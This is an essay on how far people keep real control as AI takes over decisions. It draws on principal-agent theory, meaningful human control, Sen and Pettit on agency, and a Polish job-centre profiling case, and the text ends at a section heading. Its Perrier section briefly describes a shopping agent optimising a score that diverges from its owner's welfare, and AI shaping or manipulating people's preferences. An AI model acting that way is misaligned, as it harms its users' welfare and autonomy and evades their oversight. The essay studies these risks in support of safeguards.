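# Human control and human agency as AI takes over planning and judgement

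## What it means for people to stay in control

Human control over automated decisions is the degree to which people, rather than the machines they use, decide what happens. Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) in policing and in paying out benefits, hospitals use it to identify patients who need urgent care, and armed forces use it to recommend targets. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe these uses in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Control matters for agency, the power of a person or a group to set goals and achieve them, which the economist Amartya Sen distinguished from well-being. Lawmakers who worry about agency or mistakes tend to require that a person take part in the decision. Relying on a survey by the scholar Ben Green, Crootof and colleagues count over forty government policies with such a requirement.

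That person's role can vary a great deal, even in an ordinary benefit claim. Suppose a man out of work applies for support. His file records that he missed an interview at the job centre, but it also holds a letter from the hospital where he spent that day. Software processes the file and recommends a refusal. In one office, the refusal takes effect only if an official approves it, which makes her a *human in the loop*. In another, the software issues the refusal itself, while an official watches the day's decisions on a screen and can stop or reverse any of them. She is a *human on the loop*. In a third, nobody watches the decisions, and a person looks at the file only if the claimant complains. Writers call this a *human out of the loop*, or off the loop.

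The labels have been used for weapons for well over a decade. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) gives them in almost the same form: a weapon that needs a human command, one that a human operator can stop, and one that works with no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, still uses these three categories and attributes part of the phrase's appeal to the reassurance it gives.

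Human supervision can be falsely reassuring. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if it technically had a human on the loop but supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* explains that people who supervise a largely autonomous system get bored and stop paying attention, and that the system often runs too fast, and at too large a scale, for anyone to challenge it in time. An official who watches a refusal go by every ten seconds has the same problem.

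People can also be in the loop to different degrees. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the human as a function that a program calls at certain points, and they classify arrangements by what the human's answer can change. If the person can only let the process run or halt it, they call the role trivial monitoring and group it with human-on-the-loop arrangements, even when the program waits for approval. If the program finishes its work and then gives the person a real choice, the person takes an "endpoint action". If program and person pass the work back and forth, the arrangement is involved interaction. Their example is a route planner in a car, which may offer the driver a single route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work with the driver from the first choice of where and when to travel. A benefit official who can only press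 one button to approve or another to stop would be described by her office as the person who decides, but she has the most limited of these roles.

In *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a talk at the American Economic Association's January 2026 meeting, the economist Anton Korinek (2026) described four stages in the shift of decisions from people to AI. In the first, AI is a calculator that computes while a person decides, as with a spreadsheet. In the second, it is an adviser that makes recommendations for a person to approve, as in credit scoring and the ranking of search results. In the third, it is a delegated agent that decides within objectives a person has set, which already happens in algorithmic trading and the pricing of advertisements. In the fourth, it is an autonomous actor that interprets the objectives or sets them itself. For this last stage, Korinek listed only "Frontier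 AI systems, AGI?", where AGI means artificial general intelligence.

He claims that we are moving rapidly from AI as adviser to AI as delegated agent. In the benefit office, that would move the official from in the loop to on the loop, or out of it entirely. She would no longer approve refusals. Someone else, perhaps a minister, would set the software's aim, such as few wrongful payments at low cost, and the software would decide individual cases on that basis. A person still makes a decision under delegation, but it is more general and further from the claimant. Once the software also interprets what "wrongful" means, the minister decides less too.

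Korinek asserts the speed of this move in his slides without measuring it, but algorithmic trading shows that delegation has already happened in at least one market. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, support the direction he describes. They write that developers have increasingly turned to building agents, while economists have largely continued to treat AI as a tool that firms add to production. They are more careful about the pace, writing that agents which plan and carry out long tasks with little direct oversight "may be deployed across the economy" in the coming decade. Korinek also told his colleagues that economics has barely begun to think about delegated and autonomous AI. That seems fair, but economists do have a theory of delegation among people, and much of it applies to AI.

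### Who decides in fact

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the actual power to make it. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but usually little control of it, and top executives have formal authority over the company's divisions but often rubber-stamp their proposals. The gap comes from differences in information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she will not if he knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too much, because overruling him while knowing less would probably make things worse.

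In their model a principal (the superior) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. The principal's effort gives her a probability E of learning everything about the projects; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability e. The principal's best project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far the agent's choice suits her. If she is informed, she picks her own best project. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, she approves his. Her expected payoff is therefore

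E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what the effort costs her. She has formal authority throughout, and real authority with probability E.

The marginal value of effort to the official is (1 − αe)B, and she stops where the marginal burden of effort reaches that amount. Software in the agent's place always has a recommendation, so we can set e at 1, and the value of checking becomes (1 − α)B. Studying a file then gains her a tenth of what is at stake when α is 0.9, and a hundredth when α is 0.99. The better the software serves the office's aims, the less reason the official has to study files, and the more completely the software decides. Her reduced effort is sensible, unlike *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which would push E below the level that the stakes justify.

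Volume has a similar effect. Suppose the official works 480 minutes a day and needs 40 minutes to study a file properly, so she can study 12. If 12 files arrive, she studies them all, E is 1, and the software only makes suggestions. If 240 arrive, she still studies 12 and signs the rest without studying them properly. E is now 12/240, or 0.05, and the software settles the other 228 claims, 95 per cent of the total. Her job title, her signature and her legal authority to decide are the same on both days.

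Aghion and Tirole derive the same loss of control for a superior with many subordinates, when the difficulty of attending to each one depends on how much attention she must give in total. In their analysis, urgency worsens the loss because she investigates a proposal less thoroughly when she has less time to decide. If she trusts the proposal enough, she approves it without investigating.

The figure of 0.05 rests on the assumption that she cannot tell which files need study, so each has the same one-in-twenty chance of being studied. It also follows the model in treating knowledge as all or nothing, so spending two minutes on each of the 240 files would count as knowing none of them. Suppose that proper study would lead her to reverse the recommendation in 12 of the 240 files, as with the one containing the hospital letter. If she picks files at random, she finds an average of 0.6 of these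 a day. If she can tell which they are, she studies those 12 and reverses them all, so all 240 claims end as they would have if she had unlimited time, even though she has studied only 5 per cent of the files. If there were 24 such cases, she would catch half.

Much then depends on how she can tell which cases need her attention. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling only in important matters, and they distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she chooses to give way in small ones. An official who sorts refusals by a sign she understands, such as a medical letter in the file, is in a similar position. If software does the sorting, it also determines which refusals she never sees, and a case it misjudges with high confidence is the kind that stays at the bottom of the pile. The people at the bottom lose even the one-in-twenty chance of review that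 random selection gave them. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior may give all her attention to some subordinates and none to others. They exclude such outcomes for simplicity, but a benefit office cannot ignore them.

An overseer who has not studied a case can still make some use of formal authority. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a project that would harm the principal. If the agent can prove the facts, she can refuse to approve any proposal until he shows that it is not the harmful project. A benefit office could likewise decline to sign any refusal that lacks evidence that the claimant had no valid reason for his absence. How much control this restores depends on whether the overseer can verify the evidence in far less than 40 minutes.

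One part of the theory applies poorly to software. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled puts in less effort. Aghion and Tirole show that a firm therefore does best when a superior has more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because her overload makes a promise to leave them alone credible. Overloading an official gets no extra initiative from software. It only reduces the official's control, and that loss has to be weighed against the wages the office saves.

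*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) studies a principal who can give a decision to either an AI or a person. The AI's choice is closer to what she wants, but she may also need to motivate the person to put effort into learning about the options. When she wants that effort, she is more likely to leave the decision with the person, and she will invest less in making the AI reliable. On this account, an organisation that wants informed people has to let them decide things, and it gives up some machine performance to do so.

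Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest, among other methods, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates and correcting for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. For software, the nearest equivalent is the *override rate*, the share of a machine's recommendations that the human reviewer changes. On the 240-file day with random picking, the official changes 0.6 recommendations on average, an override rate of 0.25 per cent. But an official who studied every file would have the same rate if the software were wrong only once in 400 cases, so a low rate alone does not show whether the reviewer agreed with the recommendations or did not check them.

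### When control is meaningful

Real authority concerns who decides the outcome. Philosophers and lawyers have also asked when a person controls a machine well enough to be held responsible for what it does. They usually call this level of control *meaningful human control*. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and notes that it still has no universally accepted definition.

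The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) begin their account of control, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by explaining why a human's presence is not enough. A person in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. She may lack information or options, as when her task is to press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Or she may make a real difference to the result without understanding what the system can do.

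Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base a better account of control on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The theory holds that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic may see that he ought to go into the street to help someone, but be unable to do it. The failure comes from his own mind, but the reason he recognises does not move him to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea of a mechanism to include the machines through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

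The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. It does not matter how many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if the relevant facts had been different. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The benefit software might fail in the same way. If it refuses everyone who missed an interview, it will be right about most of them, because most had no good excuse. But if removing the hospital letter from a claimant's file would not change the output, the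 software does not track illness, which we can suppose the benefit rules accept as an excuse.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a military case in which nobody meets both requirements. The programmers know the machine's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The result is a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

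On a day with 240 files, the official signs the refusal for the man who was in hospital, but she has not read the letter. She would have signed whether or not he had been ill, so her signature adds nothing to tracking. It may not provide tracing either, because although she knows she signed the refusal, she doesn't know that the software ignores hospital letters and has no practical way to find out. The developer does know, but assumes that officials read the files. If the case becomes a scandal, she will probably be blamed. Chiodo and colleagues apply an existing term, "moral crumple zone", to people in her position, who absorb the blame while the faulty system stays in service.

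Meaningful control can also exist without any signature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the controlling person need not be close to the decision in space or time. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer control the car when it happened. Similarly, an office with no human in the loop could satisfy both conditions if its designers had built in and tested the exception for illness, and if the head of the office understood the software and accepted responsibility for it. Peter Asaro and other critics of autonomous weapons reject this where lives are at stake, and insist that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that procedures and training might suffice in principle, though they doubt that current ones do.

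Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control requires a system to track the relevant reasons but leaves open whose reasons these are, such as an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's. A minister who wants to save money and a claimant who was ill could both accept the definition and still dispute whether the office meets it. A decision can also be under meaningful human control and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a commander as in control if he knowingly uses a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, because it does what he wants and he can answer for it. By that reasoning, an office that sets out to refuse as many sick claimants as possible, and understands exactly how its software does so, is under meaningful human control.

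### Accuracy, answerability and self-government

The benefit claim raises three questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the decision is accurate, meaning that the man gets what the rules entitle him to. Software may be more accurate than a tired official, and adding the official may not help. Crootof and colleagues warn policymakers against adding a human merely to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, because the combination has problems of its own.

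Whether someone is answerable for a decision is separate from whether the decision is right. An official who refuses a valid claim out of spite is fully answerable for that wrong decision, while a program that nobody understands may get every claim right and leave nobody to answer for it. Arrangements that serve one purpose can also harm another. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the more often a person and a program pass work back and forth, the easier it is to see how the result came about, but the harder it is to say who is responsible for it.

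Control also depends on whether people govern themselves. The refusal applies a benefit rule, which is a *collective decision*, one made for a group and binding on its members, like a law or an act of war. Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, though they call this definition problematic. Having such individuals, however many, would not show that the people under the rule had any part in making it. A colony's administrators could pay every claim correctly and be personally accountable to a ministry overseas, and the colonists would still not govern themselves.

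Korinek makes a related distinction between direct alignment, in which an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it serves society's. An efficient but biased screening program has direct alignment but not social alignment, and he looks to better institutions for the remedy. However, a system could serve a society's goals well even if nobody in that society had the power to change them. Suppose software drafts a benefit code that a parliament votes on every year, though few members have time to assess it. The parliament would be in much the same position as the official with 240 files, with formal authority over every clause but real authority only over the clauses its members had studied.

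## Why losing agency differs from losing income: the UN's 2025 Human Development Report

A parliament may pass good laws that its members have not studied, and an official may sign refusals unread in an office that gets every claim right. If people are comfortable and the decisions are sound, it is not obvious what anyone has lost. Part of the answer concerns the legitimacy of collective decisions, but the same question arises about a pension or a medical treatment, where the decision mainly affects one person. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) addresses the general question in its 2025 Human Development Report. *A matter of choice* treats expanding people's freedom and agency as both the goal of development and the main way to achieve it.

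Suppose a firm hands a manager's decisions to software but keeps paying her salary. Her *material welfare*, the part of well-being that comes from income and consumption, stays the same. Her *well-being*, how well her life goes for her, may rise if she disliked the work or fall if she was proud of it. Either way, she has less agency at work because she no longer sets or achieves goals there.

### A test for handing over decisions

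UNDP points out that nearly the same ranking algorithm could pick the next song on a playlist or the next target of an autonomous weapon. A machine's ability to make a decision is therefore a poor reason to let it do so. UNDP proposes that people hand over a decision when doing so expands their agency and freedom, and keep it when handing it over would reduce them.

Weather forecasting passes this test. Few people want to study raw weather data to work out the chance of rain, but a forecast helps them decide whether to take an umbrella and helps a farmer decide what to do with his crops. Handing over a judgement they never cared about making lets them make better decisions about things that matter to them. So agency does not always shrink when a machine takes over a choice. UNDP suggests that boring and repetitive choices, such as finding the fastest route to work, may be the best ones to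 automate.

UNDP's example of a decision that humans should keep is whether someone is a combatant or a civilian. A weapon that makes this decision does so instantly and irrevocably. People living within its range can't know which actions, such as carrying a backpack or leaving the house at night, might count against them. They lose much of their freedom of movement even if the weapon never fires at them.

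The two examples are easy because they differ in so many ways. Someone using a forecast still makes the choice and can ignore the forecast, while the weapon makes an opaque choice that nobody can reverse. Many systems fall in between, such as the software UNDP mentions that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The judge remains responsible for the decision, but how far she makes it herself depends on whether law, custom or convenience pushes her to follow the prediction. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has formal authority but may lack real authority.

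A greater difficulty is that the test leaves open whose agency counts. An autonomous weapon may well expand the agency of the commander who deploys it. Software that interviews job applicants lets an employer consider more people, but it may give them less chance to explain themselves. UNDP writes of "our" agency, which works well when the person who cedes a decision also lives with the result, as the farmer does. The benefit claimant from the job centre never decided his own claim, so he cedes nothing when software replaces the official. But he loses agency if he can no longer find out what leads to a refusal or persuade anyone that he was in hospital. To apply the test to him, we have to decide that his agency matters more here than the minister's.

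### What people in 21 countries expect

UNDP also surveyed people in 21 countries, which it grouped by their score on the Human Development Index (HDI), a measure that combines income, education and health. It asked how much "freedom of choice and control" respondents felt they had "over the way your life turns out", and how much they expected to have in five years, "as digital technologies, including artificial intelligence, become more integrated into daily life". UNDP counted answers from 8 to 10 on a ten-point scale as high control.

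| HDI group | High control now | High control expected in five years | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 44.6% | 45.8% | +1.2 |
| High | 56.5% | 57.5% | +1.0 |
| Very high | 45.4% | 32.1% | −13.3 |

People in countries with a very high Human Development Index expect a large loss of control, while people elsewhere expect almost no change. UNDP says the causes are unclear but suggests that the first group may have had more exposure to AI.

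These answers are expectations and may be wrong. Only the second question mentions AI, so the gap between the answers could also reflect other things people expect in the next five years, such as ageing or a bad economy. The change of wording alone is unlikely to explain the result, since respondents in the other countries answered the same two questions and gave similar answers to both. But the mention of AI may alarm people in rich countries more, in which case the gap would reflect their attitudes more than their control. The cut-off also affects the result, because a drop from 8 to 7 counts as losing high control, while a drop from 10 to 8 does not.

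In the column for the present, people in very high-HDI countries are about as likely to report high control as people in the least developed group, and less likely than people in between. At least in this sample, a sense of control does not simply rise with income, education and health.

### Well-being and agency, achievement and freedom

UNDP takes its idea of agency from Amartya Sen. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen considers people in terms of both their well-being and their agency, and argues that neither can be reduced to the other. He later combined this distinction with a second one, between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes the result as a fourfold grid.

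| | Achievement | Freedom to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | Ana is well fed and healthy. | Ben is hungry because he is fasting, but he has food and could eat. |
| **Agency** | Carla campaigned for clean water in the district where she grew up, and the district now has it. | Daniel has the time, money and political rights to run such a campaign, but has not started one. |

Ben is as hungry as a man with no food but, unlike that man, he is free to be well nourished. The campaign may have ruined Carla's health, but its goal was other people's water, so she can succeed as an agent even if her own life gets worse. A perfectly run welfare system could put everyone in Ana's position and still leave no one able to do what Carla did.

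Income belongs to more than one row of the grid, since it feeds Ana and also pays for Daniel's campaign. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, quotes the economist Frank Knight's remark that freedom to act is meaningless without the means of action. A person who loses her income therefore usually loses agency as well. But she can lose agency without losing income, like the manager in the example above, who kept her whole salary.

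Income also does not guarantee the freedom to live well. Sen compared countries in 1984 and found that South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. He attributed much of Sri Lanka's high life expectancy to public provision of food and health care. Sen counted this as a gain in Sri Lankans' freedom to live long, even though they did not each arrange these services themselves.

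### Getting what one would have chosen

That judgement depends on a distinction Sen drew between *effective power* and *procedural control*. I have effective power over a matter if what happens is what I would choose, and procedural control if I do the choosing. *Capability and Freedom* (Pettit, 2001) discusses Sen's example of an unconscious patient. Her doctors withhold a treatment they know she would refuse, although they think it would improve her chance of recovery. She controls nothing at that moment, but her preference still determines what happens, and Sen concludes that the doctors have served her liberty.

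A machine could take the doctors' place. Suppose software invests the savings of 100 people, 90 of whom would choose fund A and ten fund B. If it puts everyone into A, 90 people get what they would have chosen, but none of them has effective power, because anyone who came to prefer B would still get A. If the software instead learns what each saver wants and invests accordingly, all 100 have effective power, but none has procedural control.

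The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes getting what one prefers from getting it because one prefers it. Without this distinction, he argues, a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. For Pettit, a person is free only if their preference would decide the outcome, whatever that preference was.

UNDP doubts that software can follow preferences so faithfully. It argues that people's reasons for their choices reveal their agency, and that AI can observe only what they do. This seems too strong for systems that people can talk to, since a saver can explain that she wants to avoid arms manufacturers. But it is a fair warning about software that infers her wishes from past behaviour, because a saver who never changed her fund may have been content or may have forgotten about it.

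People can keep effective power without constant supervision. Pettit describes *virtual control*, in which a person accepts an arrangement because it gives her what she wants and would revise it if it stopped doing so. Most people control their accountant this way. This works only if they find out when something goes wrong, which may be harder with AI than with an accountant. UNDP notes that a system's behaviour can change suddenly and silently, so someone who was happy to delegate a choice to it may never learn that its choices have changed.

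### The kindly master and the result machine

Suppose the savings software follows everyone's wishes perfectly, but the company that runs it may drop fund B whenever it likes. Pettit holds that the savers are then not free, even if the company never drops it, because their preferences count only as long as the company allows it. He compares them to someone who lives under a kindly master and gets whatever he wants only because the master permits it.

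Pettit's argument has the same form as the one about the prisoner. If favour were enough for freedom, a servant with a harsh master could become free by learning to flatter him. Pettit thinks this absurd, and concludes that freedom requires *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere with a person at will. He acknowledges that Sen never stated this condition, but thinks Sen's reasoning supports it. On this view, the savers should ask for a right to move their money or to sue, rather than for a kinder company, which could still interfere with them at will.

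Everyone depends on somebody's goodwill, but Pettit allows that the degree varies with how hard it is for others to impose their will. A patient who trusts her doctors depends on them, but they are accountable to a court and to their profession. A company faces much weaker checks if it alone understands its software and its customers cannot easily leave.

Robert Nozick gave a different reason to care about agency in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user would believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes on her brain. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse to connect to it, partly because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them.

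The thought experiment counts against the view that only experiences matter. It is weaker evidence against the view that well-being is getting what one wants, because a person who refuses the machine evidently wants a real life. She may also refuse partly because she is attached to the life she already has. If she learned that she had been in the machine all along, she might hesitate to leave.

Nozick then imagined a *result machine*, which would bring about in the real world whatever a person would have brought about herself. This is closer to what AI might do. The novel would exist, strangers would read it, and every word would be one she would have written. She would have very strong effective power over the result but no part in making it. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them.

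### Income and meaning

If people want to do things and not merely benefit from them, more income may not make up for a loss of agency. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson compared countries' average life satisfaction in the Gallup World Poll for 2019 to 2021 with their income per head, and found a correlation of about 80 per cent. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with roughly the same gain in satisfaction.

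This pattern implies that the higher people's incomes are, the more money it would take to compensate them for lost agency. If losing a say at work lowered satisfaction as much as halving one's income, someone on $20,000 a year would need another $20,000 to make up for it, and someone on $80,000 would need another $80,000. This calculation assumes that income causes satisfaction, which a correlation between countries cannot establish.

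By contrast, when Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had "an important purpose or meaning", people in poor countries were more likely to say yes than people in rich ones. According to Stevenson, the psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this relationship disappeared once they accounted for religiosity. Stevenson also found little relationship between average income and whether people had felt proud of something they did the day before, or had done something interesting.

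Within Japan, the link between income and meaning is positive but weak. In 2024 the government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, from 0 to 10. Richer respondents tended to report more *ikigai*, but income was more strongly linked to life satisfaction, and *ikigai* was more closely linked to volunteering and community life. Stevenson concludes that income alone does very little for meaning. Her data support this conclusion better than the claim that income destroys meaning.

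None of these surveys measured agency. A devout person with almost no power over her circumstances may still find her life full of purpose. Stevenson describes women in earlier generations who found meaning in family and neighbours despite barriers to voting, opening bank accounts and running businesses. Her evidence shows that money is a poor substitute for meaning, but we need a further argument to connect meaning with the power to decide.

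The economist Ioana Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, summarises two of the threats that the philosopher John Danaher sees in automation, the subject of his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019). In the *severance problem*, AI cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world, which reduces their sense of achievement. In the *agency problem*, where "agency" has a narrower moral sense, people lose the chance to contribute something of value to others or to exercise their virtues.

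Marinescu is more hopeful. She describes Hirayama, the hero of Wim Wenders's film *Perfect Days*, who cleans public toilets with great care, photographs trees and is kind to a child in the park. She thinks his attitude makes his life meaningful and the particular job hardly matters. Yet his work leaves the toilets clean for whoever comes next. If a robot had already cleaned them, he could keep the same attitude, but his scrubbing would help nobody. Hobbies and friendships may survive automation better, because a machine that gardens does not make a person's own gardening pointless.

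Danaher's worry also depends on which decisions people hand over. The farmer who uses a forecast strengthens the connection between his effort and his harvest. If software chooses the crop, sends out the machines and sells the grain, he may earn more, but the harvest no longer depends much on his effort.

### The case for counting only well-being

Welfarists think that only well-being ultimately matters, and that agency is valuable as a means to it. They have a strong case. People usually know their own wants better than anyone else does, which is a good reason to let them choose. If a machine knew those wants better and acted on them, that reason would disappear. Economists with quite different politics have defended freedom for its results. Sen mentions Milton Friedman, who praised its "fecundity", and the socialists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner.

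People also gladly hand over decisions, and pay others to make them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of human life, in which people flourish only if they actively bring about what is good for them. Pettit agrees that this criticism would be damaging if accurate, but he thinks Sen requires only that people's preferences be decisive, which they can be while others do the work. Cohen's criticism is therefore an objection to requiring that people keep procedural control of everything, but not to requiring that they keep effective power.

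The welfarist can go further and say that economics already counts agency. If a worker turns down a job that pays $5,000 more because she would have no say in how to do it, her choice shows that having a say is worth at least $5,000 to her. Adding a separate value for agency would count it twice. Making her keep a decision she would rather delegate, for the sake of her freedom, would also override her wishes.

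Welfarists and their critics agree about the weather forecast. They can also agree about the unconscious patient if the welfarist defines well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, but a welfarist who measures it by health would have the doctors treat her. A welfarist can condemn the weapon because it kills people and frightens others. But one woman in the area might never go out at night anyway and not mind the weapon. Sen observes that, under standard consumer theory, a person loses nothing when every option except the one she would choose disappears. By that reasoning, a curfew enforced by an unpredictable weapon leaves this woman no worse off. Her freedom has plainly shrunk, as Sen would insist, but he treats its importance to her well-being as a separate question, and the welfarist can answer that the freedom she lost didn't matter to her well-being.

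Welfarists and Pettit disagree more sharply about the servant of a kindly master. A welfarist can count the risk that the master will turn cruel. If the chance is one in ten and the harm would be 50 on some scale of well-being, the risk lowers the servant's expected well-being by 5. If the master is certain to stay kind, the welfarist counts no loss, but Pettit would still call the servant unfree. I know of no example that could settle this, because the two sides agree on every fact about the servant's life. But AI systems change without notice and companies change their policies, so nobody can put the risk at zero, and both sides have reason to want safeguards.

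Stevenson's history makes it harder to justify measuring agency by its effect on satisfaction. The share of American women in paid work rose from under a third to 60 per cent by the end of the twentieth century, yet women's reported well-being fell during the 1970s and 1980s. Marinescu suspects the cause was new norms under which women were expected to have both a successful career and a successful family. If so, women's satisfaction fell as their options grew, and most people would not see that as a reason to take the options away.

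A narrower weakness of the argument from revealed preference is that choices show how much people value something only if they could choose it. The worker could compare two jobs, but a benefit claimant cannot take his claim to a rival office with more attentive officials. People also cannot buy back a share in how their society governs itself. A population could therefore grow prosperous and lose its power without ever agreeing to the exchange.

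### What welfare economics assumes about people

Revealed preference also assumes that people's preferences are their own. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Elija Perrier (2026) identifies this assumption in the First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics. The theorem holds that every competitive equilibrium is *Pareto efficient* if markets are complete and people always want a little more of something. Pareto efficient means that no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Economists often rely on the theorem to argue that markets serve people well.

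The theorem assumes that the set of beings whose welfare counts is fixed and that their preferences come from outside the economy. It also assumes that each person chooses for herself, so the one who decides is also the one who benefits, and that machines are only instruments. Perrier argues that AI undermines this simple picture of agency when it chooses on someone's behalf or influences what people want.

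Take a shopping agent that maximises a score U, when its owner's welfare is W. Perrier calls the difference D, so that U = W + D. Suppose basket A is worth 10 to her and basket B is worth 7, but the agent's score for A is 10 and its score for B is 11. It buys B, and she loses 3. The gap D is 0 for A and 4 for B. Because the agent chose B, we know that U(B) is at least as large as U(A), and substituting W + D for U gives

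W(A) − W(B) ≤ D(B) − D(A)

Her loss is at most twice the largest gap between the agent's score and her welfare on any basket she can afford. In this example, the loss is 3 and the limit is 4. If the gap is small for every such basket, her loss is small too, but to use this bound someone has to measure her welfare and the agent's score on the same scale.

Perrier's other main case is a firm that uses AI to shape its customers' attention and desires. Customers may pay low prices and say they like the service, yet lose autonomy in a way that prices don't reflect. He calls this an *autonomy externality*, by analogy with pollution, and suggests taxes, liability or regulation as remedies.

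He answers the welfarist's charge of double counting. He agrees that if people have stable, informed preferences that nobody has manipulated, their desire for autonomy can be counted like any other desire. But people also need autonomy to form such preferences. If the savings software persuaded all 100 savers to want fund A, their choices would show that the persuasion worked, but little about their welfare.

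Perrier then proves a version of the theorem that includes rights and delegation. The result holds if, among other conditions, someone has priced or governed every effect of AI on people's autonomy and has corrected every agent that would choose badly for its owner. These conditions assume away most of what people worry about, so Perrier offers the theorem partly as a way to find which condition has failed. When one fails, the market outcome might still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

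*Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a related paper with the same main title, examines the Second Fundamental Theorem, which economists use to argue that governments can redistribute income and leave the rest to markets without compromising welfare. The theorem underlies the idea that generous payments could make up for what people lose to AI. The paper objects that advanced AI may change people's preferences through persuasion, manipulation or training, and that welfare may then be poorly defined. If the AI systems that took over a decision had also taught people not to miss making it, a government could not tell whether a payment had compensated them for the loss.

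Even where preferences are sound, Perrier's theorem compares only outcomes under the same institutions, with the same protected rights. An economy in which people decide their own medical treatment could be efficient, and so could one in which software decides for them. He notes that an efficient outcome under one set of institutions may be worse than what another set would allow, so the choice between the two economies has to rest on other grounds.

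## Officials who review automated decisions: Polish job centres and European law

Many governments use software to recommend decisions and officials to approve them. Poland's job centres worked this way from 2014 to 2019. Software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which largely determined what help they could get, but a member of staff had final authority over every case. Researchers later obtained the scoring formula, the staff handbook and figures on how often staff disagreed with the software, so we know a good deal about whether staff or the software made the decisions in practice.

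The job centres had far more applicants than places, and in 2011 fewer than 13 per cent of registered unemployed people got active help such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to groups at greater risk, but about 90 per cent of the unemployed belonged to one of them, so local staff had to choose. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) argues that the labour ministry introduced the software partly to regain control over those choices. The ministry could not give the job centres orders because they belonged to local government.

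### How the software scored people

The software needed answers to 24 questions about each person. It took eight from existing records, including age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor interviewed the person and chose the other 16 from fixed lists. The formula gave each answer, or combination of answers, from 0 to 8 points, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. It added up the points under two headings, the person's "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to work, multiplied the sums by set coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. It then recommended one of three profiles.

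People in profile I, who seemed likely to find work soon, could use job placement and a few other services. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, but could lose their entitlements if they did not cooperate. Those in profile III had no right to any regular programme, and job centres hardly ever ran the special programmes meant for them. The Berlin institute HIIG puts 2 per cent of the unemployed in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

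The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found an internal report showing that ministry officials had tuned the formula's points to divide the unemployed in a ratio as close as possible to 20–60–20. The officials later changed the target to 15–70–15 without telling the public, and estimated that the change would affect the profiles of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Nobody had tested whether the scores predicted a person's chances of finding a job.

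Unlike the well-informed subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's theory, the formula had no obvious information advantage over the Polish counsellor. She sat across from the applicant and could ask anything, while the formula used only the boxes she had ticked. She still followed its recommendation nearly every time.

### Why counsellors rarely changed the result

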